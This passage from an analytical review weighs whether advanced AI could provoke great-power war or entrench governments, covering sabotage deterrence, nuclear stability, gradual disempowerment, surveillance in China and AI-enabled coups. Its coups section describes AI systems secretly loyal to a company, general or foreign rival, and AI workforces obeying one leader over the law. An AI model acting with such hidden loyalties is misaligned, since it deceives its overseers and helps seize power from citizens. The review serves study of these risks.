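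Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would need upkeep, and they do not expect it to last for decades. They argue that governments should make the escalation ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and put large data centres far from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify the centres, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

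Sabotage may not work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, citing critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, 2025). Developers can restart a damaged training run, so even successful sabotage may only delay a rival. And if better algorithms eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, as the paper expects, there may be no large data centre to attack.

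MAIM also needs attacks to be secret but the threat of them to be well known. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice the interference. But a country that blames bad luck for a failed run has not been deterred. They answer that every side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, even when a particular attack is not. This could work if rivals agreed on what would provoke an attack. But from outside, an ordinary improvement in a commercial model may look much like the start of a recursion, and a cautious state might attack both.

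The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has limits. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit one of its cities, but it may not know when a rival's research programme has advanced too far for sabotage to help. A state that fears acting too late has a reason to sabotage the programme early, and the victim then has a reason to retaliate or to hide its next project better.

### Sabotage, limited strikes and full war

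Sabotage, a limited strike and full war are different events with different risks, and an argument that one is likely may give little reason to expect the others. Sabotage can be deniable and kill nobody. A limited strike, such as a missile attack on a data centre, uses force openly and might kill a few dozen people. It could meet Uppsala's threshold for an armed conflict and still fall far below the 1,000 battle deaths that define an interstate war. In a full war, large forces fight until one side gives way or both settle.

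The inequality above allows only full war or peace. Sabotage is a third option, with smaller losses than war. In the case where Borland's chance of winning falls to 0.3, suppose that sabotaging Aven's project would keep the chance at 0.5 but lower Borland's payoff by 0.02. Peace is then worth up to 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 for war and 0.46 for doing nothing. Borland can therefore do best by sabotaging the project and staying at peace.

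AI could therefore make hostile acts more common but full war less likely, depending on how the victim responds. Aven might repair the damage and say nothing, retaliate with sabotage, or treat a strike on its soil as the start of a war. Limited strikes seem the most dangerous option short of full war, because the victim cannot pretend they didn't happen and others will expect it to respond.

### Promises of restraint

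If the commitment problem causes preventive war, a credible promise would remove the cause. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They call destroying a rival's sovereignty in this way "trampling". They argue that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, but don't claim that it is the best one.

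Governments usually back up a promise by accepting a penalty if they break it, or by spending money in advance to show that they mean it. Patell and Guest find that a decisive advantage weakens both methods. In their model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gains from domination. Damage to a country's reputation may be too small a penalty, since a dominant country would no longer depend on what others thought of it. Spending money in advance doesn't reassure a rival either, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid an attack, having even more to gain from the delay than a peaceful one. Governments also change, so a rival might trust one president and fear the next. It might also think that any president would become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

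The measures the United States could begin soon are modest. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. Secret programmes that might develop AI-derived weapons could face closer oversight. No single measure would reassure a frightened rival, and closer oversight might even lead it to suspect that new weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest hope that several measures together would have some effect.

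Their more speculative ideas are stronger:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.
- Engineers could build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack.
- A first strike could automatically shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres.

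Each of these has obvious weaknesses. A country with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. It could also build a second set of weapons without the safeguards, or make a shield falsely detect an attack. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

Their best argument is that a promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose Borland puts the chance of each at 80 per cent, given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If disaster would leave Borland with nothing, and its position would otherwise stay as strong as it is now, peace is worth at most 0.45 and Borland prefers war, which is worth 0.6. If measures of restraint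 halve Borland's estimate of the chance that Aven would trample it, to 40 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to about 26 per cent. Peace can then be worth up to 0.64, so Borland no longer has a sufficient reason to attack, even though it still doesn't trust Aven.

### Doubts about preventive war

Forecasts of preventive conflict over AI differ greatly. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, falls between them. It describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. It describes loss of control as potentially the worst of the three and raises several doubts about preventive war.

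One reason to doubt this view is that leaders may not take the threat seriously enough to fight over it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. The evidence is mixed. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But his government has also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the race will decide the country's survival. China is not obviously racing to build superintelligence either.

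An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine either of them going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. This objection is stronger than the one based on leaders' disbelief in superintelligence, because it would still apply after they came to take superintelligence seriously. In the inequality, the chance of winning now is low and the losses from war would be enormous.

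The paper's one exception is that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems are visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation quickly builds a much better one.

The exception covers the case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, but it requires leaders to have convincing evidence of the explosion while they can still stop it. If progress was as fast as the theory suggests, that evidence might come too late, and slower progress would give them time to use sabotage, build up their own AI or negotiate. Secrecy makes timely evidence harder to get, although a state that knew it might get no clear warning could decide to act on a weak one.

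AI could make war more likely even if no state chose to fight a preventive war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. It also points to Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Control of the island's factories would affect each side's future power, so the dispute over Taiwan resembles those in which Powell found bargains hardest to keep. A crisis there could begin over sovereignty and become harder to settle because of AI.

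## The view that nuclear deterrence and slow adoption prevent a great-power war

If a country's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, it can destroy the attacker's cities even if it loses every battle. Strategists call this second-strike capability. People who think AI is unlikely to cause a great-power war base their view mainly on this capability and on the years that economies and armies take to adopt a new technology.

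Fearon's work on bargaining helps explain preventive war, but in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues he argues that AGI would not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have predicted that each of these would cause a military revolution.

### What nuclear weapons changed

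Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's people. Nuclear weapons removed that step, as the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and about 7 per cent of the United States'. It can deter an invasion alone because it has nuclear weapons. Otherwise, it would need a powerful ally to be safe from a determined major power. If the United States has no safe way to invade a country so much smaller and poorer, then even enormous growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

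The costs of war in the example of Borland and Aven show why. When war cost each side 0.1, it was worth 0.6 to Borland and peace at most 0.46, so Borland attacked. Now raise both costs to 0.5 and change nothing else:

- War is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- Peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.82.

Borland's chance of winning still falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but it no longer has enough reason to fight. War would hurt Borland more, and Aven would concede more to avoid it.

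The 0.82 figure is based on Borland getting the best available terms. If Aven conceded everything at first but nothing after the shift, peace would be worth only 0.1 to Borland, which would still prefer war. Borland would prefer peace only if its losses from war exceeded 0.6, as they easily could in a nuclear war.

Fearon leaves open the possibility of war between nuclear powers. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The danger of escalation is therefore greatest where both sides care intensely, and his examples include Taiwan and Kashmir.

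### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

The example in which Aven gained a decisive advantage assumed that it could fight without suffering any losses. To do so against a nuclear-armed Borland, Aven would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of Borland's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. As an illustration, suppose it had 100 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per target it would be about 90 per cent, leaving roughly one chance in ten of losing a city. The attacks might not be independent, however, because a single flaw in the attacker's software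 could make many of them fail together.

Nobody could measure the real figures either. Engineers can learn from the daily operation of an air traffic system, but a country cannot rehearse a first strike on its rival and would have to rely on simulations. Fearon argues that even an AGI would struggle to show that its simulations were any good.

The defender can also make its weapons harder to find by building decoys and moving the weapons at random. No AI can predict a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. In a later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Geist and six coauthors also expect AI to improve both searching and deception, so that neither side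 wins outright. Because Geist contributed to both works, the report is only partly independent support.

Fearon argues that a rival that disabled Borland's command system with a cyberattack would gain only a temporary advantage, and would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government to disarm Borland. Borland could protect the system by disconnecting more of it from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

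He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that lost faith in missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, using the same routes as drug smugglers.

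Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and nuclear officers. He considers this fanciful, and says that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems. He also objects to countering every proposed defence by imagining another AGI capability. If any capability is allowed, he says, no policy except destroying all AI research would make sense.

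Fearon's case is weaker for the period before new defences are built. A new way of tracking submarines might work for several years before the other side adapted, and he accepts that politics and bureaucracy would affect how quickly it did. He doubts that a leader would launch a planned attack in that period, since it would still be complex and untested. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The countermeasures are also dangerous. Nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities might preserve deterrence, but they would make an accident or theft much worse.

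### The dangers that deterrence leaves

Deterrence gives less protection to countries without nuclear weapons and to disputed territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AGI might help its first users win similar victories. Fearon also thinks it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects defenders to benefit most once several countries have the technology, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Hacking might also make governments less willing to start a war, since they couldn't be sure their own weapons would work.

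He is more concerned about how AGI could help terrorists. If it let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious germ, someone among the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation and of infecting their own populations, but these may not restrain an individual or a small group. Such groups have had trouble making and spreading biological weapons on a large scale, but a germ that spread from person to person would remove much of that difficulty.

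Fearon's other concern is what he calls "mass subversion". He thinks many groups would probably use AGI to spread competing stories until people trusted nobody. He doubts that an owner of AGI could use it to persuade most of a country to believe whatever the owner wanted. The loss of trust would make it harder for governments to act on any problem, including those caused by AI. This would weaken a state from within even if deterrence prevented war. Fearon doesn't claim that it would cause domestic breakdown, and he presents his ranking of the dangers as a guess.

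The United States and China have a common interest in keeping mass-casualty weapons away from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the biology behind such weapons is also useful in medicine, so controls would be difficult to design and enforce. Fearon expects even less from agreements to limit propaganda.

### Why a lead in AI may take decades to matter

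Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it across many industries, rather than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools in one industry after another, helped by the many ordinary engineers it had trained who could adapt them. Japan later led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, partly because the rest of Japan's economy was slower to adopt computers.

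These changes took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that reached AGI a year before its rival would have only a small lead in a process lasting decades. The rival would have time to catch up or bargain, and would face no fixed deadline for acting. However, Ding's theory is about how one great power overtakes another, so it is no reason to expect the eventual shift in power to be small.

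*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that change will be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI research, the development of useful products, and their adoption by people and organisations. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, ministries and armies reorganising themselves around AI within a year or two would be much stronger evidence against this argument than rapid progress in what models can do, like that of 2026.

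War may be a particularly difficult setting for AI. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), commercial AI succeeds partly because it works within stable institutions, which war may not provide. An online shop can learn from millions of similar purchases, but an army has few comparable battles to learn from, and its enemy is trying to mislead it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says the United States and China are in a contest to adopt AI rather than an arms race, and notes that AI receives only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He thinks large swarms of networked drones will probably change warfare, but over several decades.

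Fearon uses the same example. An AGI might have a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train soldiers. They would also disagree about the change because some units and companies would lose from it, and better AI could not remove those conflicts of interest even if it helped with the engineering.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees about the pace of adoption. In his chapter of the same collection, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He admits that organisations may not use them for all of it, and that military purchasing is slow. But he expects competition to make delay too risky, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. This is a good reply to the claim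 that bureaucracy will always slow adoption. It is a weaker reply to Ding, because the industrial powers he studied also competed fiercely and still took decades to adopt new technologies.

Either part of this view could hold without the other. If adoption is fast, nuclear weapons may still prevent a great-power war. Slow adoption would also reduce the danger of war between countries without nuclear weapons.

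### Six routes to war, and what leaders believe

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examine six ways that AI might help cause a war, including a shift in the balance of power. They conclude that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

Mueller's chapter explains that for AI to lead states into war, it would have to make leaders more interested in using force, perhaps out of fear or overconfidence, and deterrence would then have to fail. Much of the debate concerns the first condition. Mueller thinks the second is less likely to be met, since states have often been rivals but have rarely gone to war with each other, particularly in the past eighty years. That record is reassuring, but it is short and includes several crises that came close to nuclear war. Mueller leaves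 aside the possibility that AI could take control of weapons and start a war itself, which he thinks is unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

Fearon's argument is weakest against Mueller's point that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, even mistaken ones. Leaders who expect a decisive loss may take desperate risks, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects in a long war. Mueller therefore advises the American government not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. But the government has little control over how others describe AGI, since AI companies attract investors by making large claims. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a great deal of hype on the subject and cites Hendrycks and colleagues' argument as an example.

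However, a false belief about the future doesn't make fighting now less destructive. Aven already has nuclear weapons, and Borland knows it. If a war today would destroy Borland's cities, fear of Aven's future AI is a poor reason to start one. That fear is more likely to lead to smaller attacks, such as hacking or the assassination of researchers. Mueller points out that such attacks can require so few resources that they are worth trying even when they will probably fail, and that threats of retaliation do little to stop an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Deterrence therefore works less well against sabotage than against invasion. Since a small conflict can grow, weak deterrence of sabotage also makes a large war somewhat more likely.

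Existing AI might also worsen leaders' decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. But *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that even with a human present, current systems could worsen people's blind spots in a crisis, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. Deterrence assumes that leaders can see how much they would lose in a war, so this objection applies even if every submarine stays hidden.

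Some leaders may want to give up control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its defence. The threat seemed more credible to them when an automated system would carry it out. Automating the threat is like making a bid in Fearon's auction that the bidder cannot withdraw. It might persuade NATO to stay out, which would avoid a great-power war but leave Estonia to be conquered. If NATO intervened anyway, the system might launch the attack. The experiment measured reactions to a hypothetical scenario, so it doesn't show what a government would do.

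### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that reaching AGI quickly could make relations between the great powers more stable. She sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how much progress the others have made. States tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival's new technology is for. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

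She also expects AGI itself to help. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, for instance, or estimate the effects of sanctions. Governments and companies could run their own simulations but agree on some assumptions and formats, so that they had similar expectations of what would happen in a crisis. She accepts that leaders might trust bad predictions.

Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. Companies in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that had once held back models for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks. He argues that if armies behaved the same way, they could put unreliable systems in charge of decisions that once took people hours.

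One possible result is a "flash war", in which two countries' automated defences respond to each other so fast that serious fighting begins before anyone understands why. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when automated trading drove prices down within minutes. Neither government would have to decide that fighting was worthwhile, so fear of the consequences would do little to prevent such a war. Human control over the use of force would help more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine error and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks to nuclear stability, but notes that AI's effects may change as people gain experience with it.

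Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they imagine different races. Kreps imagines a quick and reasonably open one, in which governments can see test results and how much computing power rivals use, while Brundage imagines one that is secretive and careless. Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, which is the biggest problem with her proposal. A government that believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage has little reason to be open. If Fearon is right that no such advantage exists, and governments come to believe him, openness and going slowly would both be less risky. Brundage's proposals, which include common safety standards and inspections that protect trade secrets, would provide some of the openness Kreps wants without a faster race.

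### Preparing to lose the race safely

Governments that trust deterrence still need a policy on AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from the Cold War, when certain developments stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

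If neither Borland nor Aven thought second place would be fatal, neither would have much reason to attack. Rideout could therefore help even if Fearon has underestimated AGI, provided the countermeasures were ready in time. It also gives a government a way to address false beliefs, since a leader who has seen the preparations may be less likely to panic.

Rideout conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to leave large data centres exposed to attack. If Aven protected its project, Borland would lose an easy way to slow it down and might become more frightened, at least until it had built its own defences. Mueller accepts that there is a trade-off between protection and reassurance, but argues that backup facilities and better ways to trace attacks threaten nobody. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes combining resilience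 with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

Protection would be expensive, and most of the money would be spent before anyone knew whether the protection was necessary. Spare capacity and tighter security also slow a company down. Private companies own much of the American AI industry, and Mueller warns that they could resist such measures unless they were convinced of the need.

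## The view that AI makes governments harder to overthrow

Every government relies on people to pay taxes, guard its buildings and carry out its orders. When enough of them refuse, the government falls. If AI could do most of their work, a government might survive discontent that would once have brought it down. AI could then shift power between states without causing domestic breakdown in any of them, although citizens might have little say in how they were ruled.

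Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a detailed case for this view, though they intend it as a warning. They ask how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. In their account, elections are only one reason governments serve their citizens. Governments also need citizens' work and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect this need matters more.

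### Taxes, security forces and the law

A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to keep people educated and employed, and people who pay for the state can demand a say in running it. Both pressures would weaken if most of a country's income came from AI. In the earlier tax example, Borland's government got three-quarters of its revenue from wages, which made up 60 per cent of national income. If AI cut the wage share to 10 per cent and tax rates stayed the same, wages would supply only 18 per cent of revenue. Total revenue would fall from 24 to 16.5 per cent of national income, but if the economy also grew by half, the government would collect slightly more than before while relying far less on taxes on wages.

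The combined-crisis view also starts from a fall in wages, but it predicts that the government will run out of money. Whether it does will depend on growth and on the government's ability to tax the owners of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. They propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that would be collected by the government of the customer's country. Borland could then tax AI that it rents from Aven.

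Irwin and colleagues hope such a tax would help protect citizens from losing influence. It could pay for public services, but it would also make the government's income depend less on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues see this problem in any scheme to redistribute the gains from AI, because people who live on state support have less power over the state than people who pay for it.

Governments also depend on their security forces. A ruler can't treat soldiers and police too badly, or do too much harm to the communities they come from, because the forces could overthrow him or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints. AI might also detect a protest movement early enough for the government to break it up.

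The argument about law is more speculative. Judges and officials have discretion in applying the law, so they can soften or resist an unjust order. AI could take over some of this work, and might make the law so complicated that citizens needed AI to understand it. This would make a government harder to challenge in court, but it would do less than an automated police force to keep the government in power.

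Governments would have reason to automate this work because AI is cheaper than a large bureaucracy, and an AI official doesn't take bribes or build up a personal following. A state that kept people in these jobs might also fall behind its rivals, and fear of this could push a government to stop depending on its own citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could come to rely on AI so heavily that they, too, lost control of important decisions. A government could then be almost impossible to overthrow even though no dictator, or anyone else in particular, was in charge of it.

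### Railways and the mass army

In the nineteenth century, technology had the opposite effect and made rulers need more people. Before the railway, an army of millions would soon have starved, because it had to live mainly off the land it marched through. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the wartime armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies averaged about two million more soldiers after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. The share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points, which is more than the eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent.

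The share fell back to roughly its old level after 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons made huge armies less useful. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this second finding, partly because the great powers have fought few wars since then.

Mass armies may have forced rulers to make concessions. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites had to give people a reason to fight, so they provided more public services, kept less of the country's wealth for themselves and promoted a shared national identity. If AI replaced soldiers, rulers would have less reason to do any of this.

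However, the link between mass armies and political rights is loose. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1873 in Japan and 1874 in Russia, none of which was a democracy at the time, and to 1916 in Britain, where most men already had the vote. Democracies didn't take the vote away when their armies shrank after 1970, and many dictatorships became democracies in the following decades. Rights can therefore outlast the military need that may have helped to create them. But governments in those decades still needed taxpayers and workers, so this record doesn't show what would happen if they stopped needing soldiers, taxpayers and workers alike.

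### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence that AI helps a government keep control, in *AI-tocracy*. They studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition in the 2010s, a much narrower technology than the general-purpose AI of 2026. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

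Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

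Finding out whether the technology worked was harder because police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured it. The rise was about a quarter smaller where police already had one standard deviation more AI. It was about half as large where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no difference.

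AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the explanation that places that bought a lot of AI were simply better governed. The main result is still not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

The purchases also helped China's AI industry. Two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, some of them for commercial customers. The same spending could therefore strengthen a government's control at home and its position abroad.

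Beraja and colleagues measured unrest in years when no Chinese prefecture was close to domestic breakdown, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. A tool that prevents one protest in four might do much less against a nationwide revolt, when the police have too many identified protesters to pursue and may themselves be divided.

In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities within days, despite the country's surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions the next month. But police traced and detained some of the protesters afterwards, which may have made others less willing to join the next protest.

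Other research supports parts of the argument. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance systems arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict, since a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest.

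*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, 2023) argues that repressive governments have worse data for training AI because people who fear punishment hide what they think. Language models may get around some of this, because they can read private messages on a scale that once required many informers. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts promoting a tool that, according to its users, monitored protests in the West for Chinese security services. This is evidence that governments may want such tools, but it doesn't show that the tools reduce unrest. There seems to be no research yet on language models equivalent to the work on facial recognition.

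### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit et al. and Irwin et al. both compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its revenue mainly from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxing its people. There are decades of useful evidence on rentier states, but it is mixed. The ruling families of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar have been in power for generations, while Nigeria, Angola, Iraq and Libya, which also have oil, have all had civil wars.

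Researchers disagree about whether oil makes states more stable on average. Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) covered 107 countries and found that regimes with more oil lasted longer and faced less civil war and protest. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that oil producers in the developing world were more likely to be autocracies but also to have civil wars.

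*Resource Curse or Rentier Peace?* (Basedau and Lay, 2009) reconciles these results by distinguishing a country's dependence on oil from its oil income per person. Nigeria depends heavily on oil but must divide the income among a huge population, while Qatar has enough to make its citizens rich. Countries with very high oil income per person had less civil war. They could afford generous benefits and strong security forces, and many had a powerful foreign protector. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending and sent troops to protect the monarchy in neighbouring Bahrain. Libya was also rich in oil, but its ruler had few foreign allies, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

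The location of the oil and the stability of its price also matter. A region with oil may want to secede and keep the income, as Biafra tried to do in Nigeria in 1967. Algeria's government had to cut spending after oil prices collapsed in 1986. Riots followed in 1988, and a civil war began in 1992 after the army cancelled an election that Islamists were winning.

AI income would therefore protect a government best if it was large relative to the population, fairly steady and under the government's control. Aven might meet these conditions. Borland, which rents its AI from Aven, would be more like an oil importer, with poorer workers and no windfall to pay them off. It would also depend on Aven, its rival, to keep its police systems running. AI might make the leading country's government more secure and weaker governments less secure.

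The Gulf states are evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. Most workers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so the rulers need little tax or labour from their own citizens, yet they treat those citizens generously. This may be partly because they still need loyal soldiers and officials, and because unhappy citizens could still rebel. Rulers with oil money still depend on other people. Iran's Shah had plenty of it in 1978, but striking oil workers cut off much of this income, and the army declared itself neutral the following February. AI that could both generate revenue and protect the ruler would remove more of these restraints than oil has.

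### How the same tools could unseat a government

Dictators have had more to fear from government insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Facial recognition in the streets does little to stop insiders such as generals, who already have access to the palace.

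AI could make such coups easier. In Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber operations. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

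A coup today needs many people to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to the head of an institution and not to the institution or the law.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.
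- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

An obedient AI workforce mainly helps people who already hold power. A president who had one could ignore the courts and cancel elections, and ministers could not stop him by resigning. The government would then be harder to overthrow, consistent with the entrenchment view. AI systems with secret loyalties could instead make a government easier to overthrow, because a ruler who replaced his guards with AI might find that it obeyed the company that built it, one of his generals or a foreign rival.

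Automation could protect a government from mass uprisings but expose it to a coup by a handful of insiders. Which effect is larger depends on who controls the automated systems. A ruler could divide the systems among several agencies so that none was strong enough to seize power, much as dictators have long set up rival armed forces. But rival forces can fight each other. Sudan's former ruler built up a paramilitary force partly as a counterweight to the army, and in 2023, four years after he fell, the two forces went to war with each other.

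A quick coup need not cause domestic breakdown, but breakdown becomes more likely if the coup fails halfway or several groups control parts of the automated forces. A civil war might then need very few human supporters on either side, since machines would do more of the fighting. Regular inspections for hidden loyalties and rules giving several institutions access to the best systems would reduce these dangers. These safeguards would also limit what a ruler could do, so the rulers most interested in automating their security forces may be the least willing to accept them.

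### What entrenched governments would mean for war

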